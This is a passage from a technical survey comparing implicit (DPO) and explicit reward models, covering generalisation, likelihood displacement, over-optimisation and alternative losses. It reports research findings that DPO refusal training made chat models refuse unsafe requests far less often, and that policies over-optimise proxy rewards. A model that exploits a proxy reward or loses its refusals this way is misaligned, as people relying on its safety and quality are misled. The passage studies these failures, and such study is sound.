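| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 7 / 4 / 7 |
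| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 0 / 5 / 13 |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards depend more than explicit ones on superficial cues in the tokens. These figures only partly support that. Paraphrasing the answers lowered the explicit models' results by 6.5 points and the implicit models' by 6.7, so nearly all of the gap between them was already there on the ordinary test set. Translation into French narrowed the gap to 3 points. Razin and colleagues argue that the ordinary test set already tests a change of wording, since its answers resemble the training answers in structure but use different tokens. That is plausible, but it means the paraphrased set adds little evidence of its own.

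Their second experiment gives much stronger support. They trained the models on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematical problems, and both the implicit and explicit models scored 97 per cent on held-out pairs. On the mathematics pairs from RewardBench, the explicit models scored 98.8 per cent and the implicit ones 51.5 per cent, which is hardly better than guessing. Implicit models trained on chat had done better on the same test, at 73.7 per cent, as one would expect if the models trained on mathematics had picked up cues peculiar to the RewardMATH solutions.

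The implicit rewards trained on mathematics again did better on code, with 74.0 per cent against 60.4 per cent. On chat, both kinds of reward were slightly below 50 per cent. Razin and colleagues leave the question of why implicit rewards sometimes do better in a new domain to future work.

With 200 pairs in a test set, sampling error alone is about 3 points for each accuracy. It could therefore explain small differences in the table, but the gaps of 11 points on ordinary chat and 22 points on mathematics are too large for it to explain.

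Razin and colleagues also found a much larger gap on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs than Lin and colleagues did. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the explicit models led by 2.7 points with Gemma-2B and 2.6 with Gemma-7B, and with Mistral-7B the two kinds tied. Lin and colleagues had trained on about 100,000 pairs, fifty times as many. More data may therefore close most of the gap on familiar kinds of answers, which would fit Shi and colleagues' theoretical result that DPO needs more comparisons than an explicit reward model. The two sets of experiments also used different language models and settings, so the comparison is only suggestive.

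On ordinary UltraFeedback pairs, the explicit models also scored the two answers further apart, by an average of 1.01 standard deviations compared with 0.81 for the implicit models. Razin and colleagues had shown in earlier work that policy-gradient training makes slow progress when rewards differ too little, so two reward models with the same accuracy can still differ in how well they train a policy.

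### How training on one answer changes the reward of another

To explain the gap, Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on a preference pair changes the reward of an answer outside the training data. They simplified the problem by freezing the network that produces the hidden representations, so training changes only the final layer.

In an explicit model, the final layer is the linear head. A step on the pair $(y^+, y^-)$ for prompt $x$ changes the reward of another answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ by

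$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}\big\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive weight that is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. The answer's tokens affect this change only through its hidden representation.

Suppose the preferred answer is "yes" and the rejected one is "no", with representations of (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The model has never trained on "certainly" or "nope", but represents them nearby, at (0.8, 0.3) and (−0.8, 0.3). The step raises the reward of "yes" by $2\eta g$ and that of "certainly" by $1.6\eta g$, and lowers that of "nope" by $1.6\eta g$. Training on the first pair has therefore taught the model to rank "certainly" above "nope".

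In an implicit model, the final layer has a separate list of coefficients for every token in the vocabulary. The same step changes the lists for "yes" and "no" and leaves those for "certainly" and "nope" unchanged. Suppose the probabilities start at 0.4 each for "yes" and "no" and 0.1 each for the other two, and the step multiplies the weight of "yes" by $e$ (about 2.72) and divides the weight of "no" by $e$. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.76 for "yes", 0.10 for "no", and 0.07 each for "certainly" and "nope".

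The log ratio of the current probability of "yes" to its starting probability is 0.64. For "certainly" the log ratio is −0.36, so its reward has fallen even though it means the same as the preferred answer, "yes". The reward for "nope" has fallen by the same amount, so the model still cannot rank "certainly" above "nope".

Razin and colleagues prove that this holds for single-token answers in general. The implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at 50 per cent however long training continues. The explicit model eventually ranks a new pair correctly if the direction in its hidden representations that best separates preferred from rejected training answers also separates the new pair.

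For longer answers, every token $a$ in the new answer interacts with every token $b$ in the training answers. The sign of each interaction depends on the coefficient

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - \pi(a \mid c_b) - \pi(b \mid c_a) + \sum_v \pi(v \mid c_a)\,\pi(v \mid c_b)$$

where $c_a$ and $c_b$ are the texts that come before the two tokens and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. If the tokens are the same, $\rho$ is positive, and a step that raises the training answer's reward also tends to raise the new answer's reward. If they differ but each would be likely in the other's place, $\rho$ tends to be negative. Synonyms often meet this description.

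Suppose the training answer is "A truthful reply is yes" and the new answer is "My response would be certainly". If "certainly" has a probability of 0.2 at the position of "yes", "yes" has a probability of 0.3 at the position of "certainly", and the final sum is 0.23, then $\rho$ is −0.27. If the hidden representations are similar, this pair of tokens pushes the new answer's reward down when training raises the training answer's reward. Training lowers the reward of rejected answers, so it can raise the reward of their paraphrases. Both effects can cause a paraphrase of the rejected answer to rank above a paraphrase of the preferred one.

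Razin and colleagues used these sentences in an experiment with four small models. The prompts contained statements, and the preferred answers agreed with them while the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original wordings perfectly, including on new prompts. On paraphrases such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models still scored 100 per cent, but the implicit ones scored about 2 per cent, far worse than guessing.

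This experiment is an extreme case because it uses only four preferred and four rejected wordings, and ordinary preference data are far more varied. But the researchers trained the whole network, as in their larger experiments, so the effect doesn't depend on the frozen representations in the theory. They also used Llama-3.1-8B to rule out two other causes. The gap remained when the explicit model averaged its representations over all tokens, and also when the implicit model had no reference model.

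### Does an implicit reward model have to learn to write good answers?

An older explanation is based on the generation-verification gap, which means that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. An explicit reward model only has to check answers, while an implicit one seems to have to produce them too.

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, presented at a 2025 ICML conference workshop, favours this explanation. It reports that generating high-quality answers is generally harder than telling good answers from bad ones, and that fitting the DPO objective takes a larger model. It also argues that training on token probabilities is inefficient because the vocabulary is large and many of its tokens are rare. It proposes dropping the log-softmax, the step that turns the network's raw token scores into log-probabilities. In the one-word example,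 "certainly" would then no longer lose reward when "yes" gains, but it would not gain any either, because training would still not change its coefficients. The resulting score would also no longer be a log ratio of probabilities.

Swamy and colleagues compared explicit and implicit reward models on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models. They trained three kinds of reward model from the same checkpoint on the same data. One had a linear head, one used the policy's log-probability without a reference model, and one was the standard implicit reward. The model with the linear head performed best on held-out pairs, and the standard implicit reward performed worst. The order was the same when the reward models were used to choose the best of several summaries written by a policy.

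Swamy and colleagues then varied the size of the explicit reward model. One much smaller than the policy chose summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. They take this as evidence that the reward for summaries is simple enough to learn from fewer comparisons than a policy requires.

The explicit reward model could also improve a policy that had already finished DPO training. Swamy and colleagues sampled 25 summaries per prompt, used the reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained the policy on these pairs with the same DPO settings. The policy improved without any new human preferences. Nearly tripling the number of prompts added almost nothing, which counts against the idea that the benefit comes from the amount of sampled data.

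Razin and colleagues reply that an implicit reward model can rank answers perfectly without learning to write them. Let $C(x)$ be the set of correct answers to a prompt, and suppose we want every correct answer to score at least $\delta$ more than every incorrect one. Their theorem states that some policy achieves this while satisfying

$$\pi(C(x) \mid x) \le \pi_{\text{ref}}(C(x) \mid x)\,\exp(\delta/\beta)$$

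The proof constructs such a policy by multiplying the reference probability of every correct answer by $\exp(\delta/\beta)$ and rescaling. Each correct answer's implicit reward is then $\delta$ higher than that of any incorrect answer. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 1, the factor is about 22,000. The new policy then ranks every pair correctly but writes a correct answer only about once in 45,000 attempts.

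One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles to test whether implicit reward models can recognize correct answers that they can't write. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to its start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every network. The researchers trained implicit and explicit reward models from Pythia-1B on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid route and one invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit models had an accuracy of 0.993 and the explicit ones 0.980, a difference of fewer than three pairs. The implicit models produced no valid routes when asked to write one for each training and test network.

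This refutes the claim that an implicit reward model must learn to generate correct answers. But Swamy and colleagues make a weaker claim, about how many comparisons a network needs. The theorem doesn't address that, because it shows that a suitable policy exists, not how easily training finds it. The task may also favour implicit rewards. An implicit reward is a sum of one score per token, which suits checking whether a line joins each point on a route to the next, whereas a summary is harder to judge piece by piece.

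The experiment with agreeing and disagreeing answers is harder to reconcile with the older explanation. The implicit models ranked the paraphrases backwards, even though writing "certainly" is no harder than recognising it as agreement. In the main chat and mathematics experiments, both kinds of model ranked over 99 per cent of the training pairs correctly, so limited capacity is also unlikely to have caused the gap there. For the same reason, that gap is hard to attribute to the problem Gopalan and colleagues describe, in which a network's log ratios cannot express the true reward.

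The evidence therefore better supports the dependence on tokens as an explanation for the gap in ranking accuracy. The summarisation results are consistent with both accounts, since both imply that the explicit model will rank held-out summaries better. Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may still help explain why DPO often produces weaker policies than two-stage training.

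### Results on public benchmarks

RewardBench is a public collection of test pairs on chat, safety and reasoning, with a leaderboard for all kinds of reward models. Swamy and colleagues say that the top entries fit the view that explicit reward models generalise better. However, the models on the leaderboard differ in training data as well as in how they compute the reward.

Scoring answers with a published DPO model also requires its reference model, which may not be available. When it isn't, *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests reward models under realistic changes to their inputs, sets the reference probability to 1. The score is then the answer's plain log-probability, which penalises long answers.

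Lin and colleagues ran RewardBench on their own Gemma-2B models, whose training data they controlled. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward model averaged 69.4 per cent and the implicit one 63.8 per cent. After training on Anthropic's conversations, the averages were 68.5 and 61.6 per cent. After training on Chatbot Arena data, the implicit model scored higher, with 60.1 per cent to the explicit model's 56.3 per cent.

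These results cast some doubt on the advantage of implicit rewards in new domains. Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards trained on UltraFeedback did better than explicit ones on RewardBench's mathematics and code. Lin and colleagues trained on far more of UltraFeedback and found the explicit model ahead on the reasoning part of RewardBench, by 83.0 per cent to 71.7 per cent. With the Arena data, the implicit reward led on reasoning by 73.6 per cent to 62.0 per cent. The advantage may therefore depend on the training set and its size.

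In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models can adapt to what a particular user wants. For each of 1,097 tasks, they had language models write four answers in different styles, then wrote prompts that each suited one of the four. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to teenagers at a community workshop. A reward model has to prefer the formal answer for the first prompt and the casual one for the second.

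Two of the 24 reward models they tested came from the Tulu 3 project and shared an 8-billion-parameter base model. The explicit one ranked 62.7 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 55.4 per cent for the implicit reward of the DPO-trained one. The explicit model led in all four categories, by 5 points in reasoning and 9 in chat and safety. It also picked the right answer out of four 39 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the implicit one and 25 per cent for guessing. The two may not have been trained on the same preference data, so this comparison is looser than that of Razin and colleagues. Even the best explicit model in the test, Skywork-Reward-V2, ranked only 70 per cent of pairs correctly.

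## When a higher implicit reward does not give better answers

During DPO training, the loss can fall while the model's answers get worse. The loss depends only on the margin, which is the preferred answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. If training lowers both rewards but lowers the rejected answer's more, the margin grows and the loss falls. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that no theoretical guarantee links a lower DPO loss to a higher expected reward.

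Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with an offensive statement, and annotators prefer "No" to "Never". The table shows the reference probabilities and two policies that training might produce.

| | "No" (preferred) | "Never" (rejected) | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Policy A | 0.760 | 0.140 | 0.100 |
| Policy B | 0.097 | 0.018 | 0.885 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, both policies have a DPO loss of 0.644, down from 0.693 at the start. But under policy B, the log-probability of "No" has dropped from −0.51 to −2.33 and that of "Never" from −1.20 to −4.02. As in the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the lost probability has gone to an answer outside the preference data, in this case "Yes".

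### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the preferred answers become less probable on average even though the loss has fallen. They consider it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if those answers are much worse.

"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" first tests whether DPO can make a preferred answer less likely in the simplest possible case. Three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters had to say in one token whether they agreed with a statement. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt with a single pair of answers, and repeated this with ten different prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never",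 the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and variants of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of it went to harmless variants such as "yes" in lower case. Such drops had previously been attributed to conflicts between training pairs or between the tokens of a long answer, but this experiment used only one pair at a time and one-token answers.

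The cause lies in how the network represents the tokens. Let $W_z$ be the final layer's list of coefficients for token $z$. A DPO step moves the hidden representation in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, so the raw score of every token changes in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-} \rangle$$

Suppose each list has one coefficient, which measures how negative the word is: 2 for "No", 3 for "Never" and −2 for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is −1, so a step of size 1 changes the three raw scores by −2, −3 and +2. Applying these changes to the reference probabilities in the table gives policy B. The step raises "No" relative to "Never" by moving away from negative words in general, so "Yes" gains the most. Real lists have thousands of coefficients, and training also adjusts the coefficients themselves, which pushes "No" back up. Displacement occurs when this push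 is too weak to offset the drop.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts how much a pair will contribute to displacement. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the hidden representations at every position of the preferred answer, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected answer. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

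If $H^+$ is (3, 1), a similar rejected answer with a sum of (4, 1) scores 3, and a dissimilar one with a sum of (−1, 3) scores −10. The researchers sorted pairs from UltraFeedback by this score and trained a separate model on each group of 512 pairs. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor the similarity of their final hidden representations predicted these changes.

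### Refusal training that led to fewer refusals

Razin and colleagues then trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model chose between answers of the same type. For over 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so these pairs were much like "No" and "Never".

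After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. The training data contained nothing meant to make the models more helpful, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the drop.

The proposed remedy is to keep only the pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Training on the lowest 5 per cent raised the refusal rate, as did keeping up to 15 per cent, but the rate fell again with more than that. Another common remedy is to add a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term to the loss, which directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred answer. This also prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Filtering discards at least 85 per cent of the pairs, which is expensive if each one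 required a human judgement.

These 2024 results come from small models, and later work has found further causes and some limits to the remedies. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that updates on isolated pairs had the intended effect, but training on a larger dataset also raised the probability of answers close in meaning to the preferred ones. It suggests this spillover may contribute to displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning. Few answers to such problems are correct, so displaced probability will probably shift to a wrong one.

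Some reports of displacement describe a milder effect. In *ACPO* (2026), which trained models on images and text, the implicit reward of the preferred answers under DPO rose briefly and then declined to about +2, while that of the rejected answers fell to −25. A reward of +2 means the preferred answers were still more probable than under the reference model, so this isn't displacement as Razin and colleagues define it.

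Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the KL penalty. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a modified objective in which the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. If $t$ is an answer's probability divided by its reference probability, the penalty on it is proportional to $t \log t$. This function is lowest at $t = 1/e$, so the penalty is smallest when the answer has about 37 per cent of its reference probability. Under the modified objective, every answer in the data ends up at or below that level if some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward. The ordinary objective gives the same loss without this consequence, so the theorem shows only that the loss permits displacement.

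Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses a penalty that is lowest at $t = 1$. It reduced displacement in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and performed about as well as DPO. It also changes the implicit reward to $\beta (\log t)/t$, which falls once $t$ exceeds 2.7. An answer whose probability has grown a hundredfold therefore scores lower than one whose probability has grown by 10%, which makes the new reward awkward for ranking answers.

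The SFT term can keep preferred answers probable without protecting the model's other abilities. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with this term and with log ratios averaged over tokens. The average log ratio stayed within 0.1 of zero for preferred answers and fell to −14.2 for rejected ones, so at least 96 per cent of the margin came from making rejected answers less likely. Accuracy at extracting details from financial filings barely changed, but accuracy at sorting requests into five categories fell by 30 points. Most of the training pairs favoured long analytical answers, while the sorting task requires only a label. Yuan suspects that this mismatch explains the difference but did not test it, and did not run a comparison without the SFT term.

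### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the effects of over-optimising a policy against an explicit reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators to label the data for a second reward model, then trained a policy to increase the second model's score. That score is only a proxy for the gold score, and raising it too far can lower the gold score.

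Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO has this problem too, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ and the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses. SLiC stops increasing the margin once it reaches a set value. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate first rose and then fell. With a small $\beta$, most models performed best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse.

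The smallest model moved furthest from its reference under the same settings and began to deteriorate almost immediately. The largest was more resistant, and with IPO it hardly deteriorated at all. The researchers fitted the win rates with the formula that Gao and colleagues had used for explicit reward models:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

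Here $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the data support a rise and fall but not this particular formula.

Among models of the same size, neither the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs nor the loss had a discernible relation to the win rate. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the highest accuracy may therefore pick one whose win rate has already declined. A fall in the preferred answers' probability doesn't reliably indicate a decline either. If the reference model has already learned to imitate the preferred answers, their average log ratio is roughly $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which can only go down as the policy changes. In these experiments, the win rate improved during the first part of that fall.

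This result is also from 2024, and the researchers lacked the computing power to test larger models. Yuan cites consistent later evidence from a 2026 study by Pollanen, in which Llama models with larger margins did worse on logic tasks, with a correlation of −0.91 across values of $\beta$.

### Losses that address particular faults

Researchers have proposed dozens of replacements for the DPO loss. The four below each change the score or what the loss asks of it.

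| Method | Fault in DPO | Score for an answer | Aim of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | The margin grows without limit | $\tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ | A margin of exactly ½ |
| KTO | Training needs pairs | $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - z$ | Above zero if good, below if bad |
| SimPO | The reward doesn't match the probability of the text | $\frac{\beta}{\lvert y \rvert} \log \pi_\theta(y)$ | A margin above $\gamma$ |
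| IRPO | The reference model may be poor | $\beta \log \pi_\theta(y) - \beta \log \frac{d(y)}{1-d(y)}$ | As large a margin as possible |

**IPO.** The DPO loss has no minimum for a pair that annotators always rank the same way. Azar and colleagues introduced identity preference optimisation (IPO) in 2023 because, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts, they expected DPO to drift towards giving one answer every time. IPO's underlying reward is the chance that an answer beats one drawn from a fixed policy, which always lies between 0 and 1. The loss is

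$$\left( \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)} - \frac{1}{2\tau} \right)^2$$

With $\tau$ at 0.1, IPO's loss is lowest when the two log ratios differ by 5, and it rises if they differ by more. This target can be too small to correct the reference model's ranking. If the rejected answer's log-probability starts 8 ahead under the reference model, as in the earlier example, it is still 3 ahead when IPO reaches its target, so the rejected answer is still about 20 times as probable as the preferred one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that zero loss guarantees the wrong order in such cases.

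IPO also limits only the gap between the two answers. It doesn't keep either answer's own probability near the reference, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out. Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO as well.

A single rating comes without a second answer to compare, so KTO compares the answer's implicit reward $r$ with $z$, which is $\beta$ times the current model's KL divergence from the reference model. The loss is $\lambda_+[1 - \sigma(r - z)]$ for a good answer and $\lambda_-[1 - \sigma(z - r)]$ for a bad one. Developers can adjust the weights $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$ to compensate when one label is much rarer than the other.

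If $r$ is 0.3 and $z$ is 0.1, the loss is 0.45 for a good answer and 0.55 for a bad one, with both weights at 1. The loss curve flattens at both ends, so an answer whose score strongly contradicts its label has little influence. This protects against wrong labels, which DPO weights heavily, but KTO also learns little from difficult examples with correct labels. *KTO* (2024) reports results that match or beat those of pair-based methods.

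In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) examined training pairs that a DPO model's implicit reward ranked correctly. In almost half of them, the model gave the preferred answer a lower average log-probability per token than the rejected one. They therefore used this average as the reward and dropped the reference model. A ten-token answer with a log-probability of −8 has an average of −0.8, and a forty-token answer with −24 has an average of −0.6, so the longer answer scores higher despite its lower total.

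On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a stronger model, a Mistral model trained with SimPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 21.5 per cent, compared with 15.1 per cent for DPO. When SimPO's reward was not divided by answer length, the win rate was only 11.9 per cent and the model produced long, repetitive text. Raising the required margin $\gamma$ kept improving the reward's accuracy on held-out pairs, but the win rate rose and then fell.

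**IRPO.** DPO ties the policy to its reference model even when that model is poor. *IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the policy close to $\pi_w$, the unknown policy that wrote the preferred answers, and penalises text typical of $\pi_l$, the policy that wrote the rejected ones. Solving this objective as in DPO gives a reward of $\beta \log \pi_\theta - \beta \log (\pi_w/\pi_l)$. IRPO estimates the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ by training a classifier $d$ to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, since $d/(1-d)$ equals this ratio when the classifier is optimal.

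Suppose the classifier gives the preferred answer 0.8 and the rejected answer 0.3. Their odds are 4 and 0.43, and the log of the ratio between them is 2.2. The margin is therefore positive only when the policy's log-probability for the preferred answer is more than 2.2 above its log-probability for the rejected one. DPO takes this threshold from the reference model instead. If the reference model's log-probability is 8 higher for the rejected answer, the threshold is −8.

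With length normalisation, IRPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four of the researchers' settings, but SimPO beat IRPO in three of them. IRPO is faster to tune. The researchers estimate that a full search over its hyperparameters takes 11 hours, compared with 27 for SimPO, which is very sensitive to $\gamma$. The results don't clearly support their explanation, because IRPO gained 2.7 points over DPO with the weakest reference model and 5.7 with a much stronger one.

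Independent comparisons give little reason to expect a new loss to help much. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained 20 variants of DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, five times each, and none was significantly better than the original. The best variant scored 4 points higher, though, and with so few runs the test could have missed a real improvement. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) tried IPO, KTO and two other variants for writing product reviews and also found no consistent gain.

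### Scoring answers without a reference model

Removing the reference model cut memory use by about 10 per cent and training time by about 20 per cent in the SimPO experiments, but it also changes what the score means. Suppose a ten-token answer contains a rare surname with a log-probability of −6, and its other tokens average −0.3. Its SimPO score before scaling is −0.87, compared with −0.30 for the same sentence with a common word instead of the surname. If preference training has changed neither sentence's probability, both log ratios are zero. The SimPO score therefore mixes what the model learned from preferences with how common the wording was before that training.

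SimPO also loses the link to the KL-penalised objective, and with it the proof that the score represents a reward for which the policy is optimal. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a SimPO model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate, because nothing explicitly keeps it near its starting point. They did not see this happen with careful tuning.

None of this has made the score worse at ranking in the available tests. SimPO's reward was more accurate than DPO's on held-out pairs, and Swamy and colleagues ranked summaries better with plain log-probabilities than with log ratios.

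### Explicit reward models and fresh samples

Jang and colleagues report results for the same Llama 3 model trained on two different preference sets. For both sets, the model wrote its own answers and an explicit reward model picked the best and worst, but the second set used a stronger reward model. With the second set, DPO's win rate rose from 39.0 to 46.6 per cent and IPO's from 35.9 to 48.0. Switching from DPO to SimPO on the first set gained only 4.5 points. Better labels from an explicit reward model thus raised the win rate more than a better loss did, but GPT-4 judged the answers, and the stronger reward model may simply match GPT-4's preferences more closely.

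Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO, which trains on fresh samples, can outperform both ordinary DPO and the two-stage pipeline when the reward model and policy have the same limitations. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports better overall results from training a vision-language model in three successive rounds than in one.

But sampling from the current model doesn't prevent displacement. The refusal experiment used the models' own answers, which were often too alike. DPO caused no displacement when it used answers written by other models and labelled by people.

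Combining an explicit reward model with the policy's own samples also does not protect abilities that the preference data don't cover. Jang and colleagues tested their Llama 3 models on school mathematics problems. The original model solved 78.1 per cent of them, while the models trained on preferences solved 51.2 per cent (DPO), 56.6 per cent (SimPO) and 54.6 per cent (IRPO). The training answers were generated before preference training began, so the experiment does not show whether sampling new answers throughout would have limited the loss.

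## Rewards for single tokens and reasoning steps

Since an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, its implicit reward is too:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Computing these terms requires no further training. But the DPO loss contains only their sum, so it isn't obvious that a single term means anything.

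### What a token's score measures

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as a separate action. The token at position $t$ receives an immediate reward $r_t$, which may be zero for every token but the last. The text before that token has a value $V_t$, the highest expected total reward any policy can achieve from there to the end of the answer, after subtracting the KL penalty.

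Choosing the next token is then the same problem as choosing a whole answer, with $r_t + V_{t+1}$ as the reward. The formula for the best policy also carries over, with $V_t$ in place of $\beta \log Z(x)$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

At the optimum, a token's score is therefore its immediate reward plus the change it makes to the expected future reward.

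Suppose a model starts solving an equation with either "Factor" or "Guess", and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. The reference model reaches the right answer 90 per cent of the time after "Factor" and 10 per cent of the time after "Guess". The only reward is 1 at the end for a right answer, and $\beta$ is 1. The value is $\log(0.9e + 0.1) = 0.93$ after "Factor", 0.16 after "Guess" and 0.62 at the start. If we treat the rest of the answer as a single token, the scores are as follows.

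| Answer | First token | Rest of the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Factor", right | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| "Factor", wrong | 0.31 | −0.93 | −0.62 |
| "Guess", right | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| "Guess", wrong | −0.46 | −0.16 | −0.62 |

"Factor" receives no reward itself but scores 0.31 because it makes a correct ending more likely. The same correct ending scores 0.07 after "Factor", where it was likely, and 0.84 after "Guess", where it was unlikely. A token's score therefore depends on the tokens before it and on what the model would probably write next.

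The score also doesn't identify what the annotators were rewarding. If "Factor" itself earned 0.5 and every ending after it earned 0.5 less, all the scores in the table would stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the representation theorem for whole answers extends to tokens if rewards that differ only by such shifts are treated as equivalent.

They have less evidence that real training produces useful token scores. They trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on preferences between whole summaries, then inserted two errors into a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer. They changed a salary of 38,000 to 250,000 and an entry-level position to a management one. The token scores changed at both errors and hardly changed elsewhere. This is a good illustration, but a few examples aren't enough to estimate how often the scores identify an error.

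They also tested beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the most probable ones. If the policy is optimal, the most probable partial answer also has the highest sum of reward so far and future value, after the KL penalty. Keeping five partial answers raised the win rate by 10 to 15 per cent on 256 test prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate.

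### Step rewards from right and wrong answers

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the complete solution. Training a process reward model usually requires a label for every step. For the PRM800K dataset, people checked the steps. Math-Shepherd automates the labeling by having a model continue the solution several times from each step and counting how many continuations reach the right answer. With ten steps and eight continuations per step, one solution requires 80 continuations.

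Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, needed only the final answers. They defined the reward of a solution as the log ratio $r(y)$ between the model being trained and its reference, and trained the model to predict whether the answer was right. With a label $l$ of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the cross-entropy loss is

$$-\,l \log \sigma\big(r(y)\big) - (1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(r(y))\big)$$

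The sum of token scores up to the end of step $t$ then serves as the value $q_t$ of the solution so far, and the reward for the step is $q_t - q_{t-1}$. Yuan and colleagues call this an implicit process reward model. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for any process reward model that needs no step labels.

Here is a three-step solution to a problem about a £40 shirt with 25 per cent off and a £5 voucher. The log-probabilities are invented, and $\beta$ is 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used.

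| Step | Log-probability, trained model | Log-probability, reference | Step reward | Partial sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent of 40 is 10 | −4 | −6 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 40 + 10 = 50 | −12 | −6 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| 50 − 5 = 45 | −5 | −4 | −0.05 | −0.25 |

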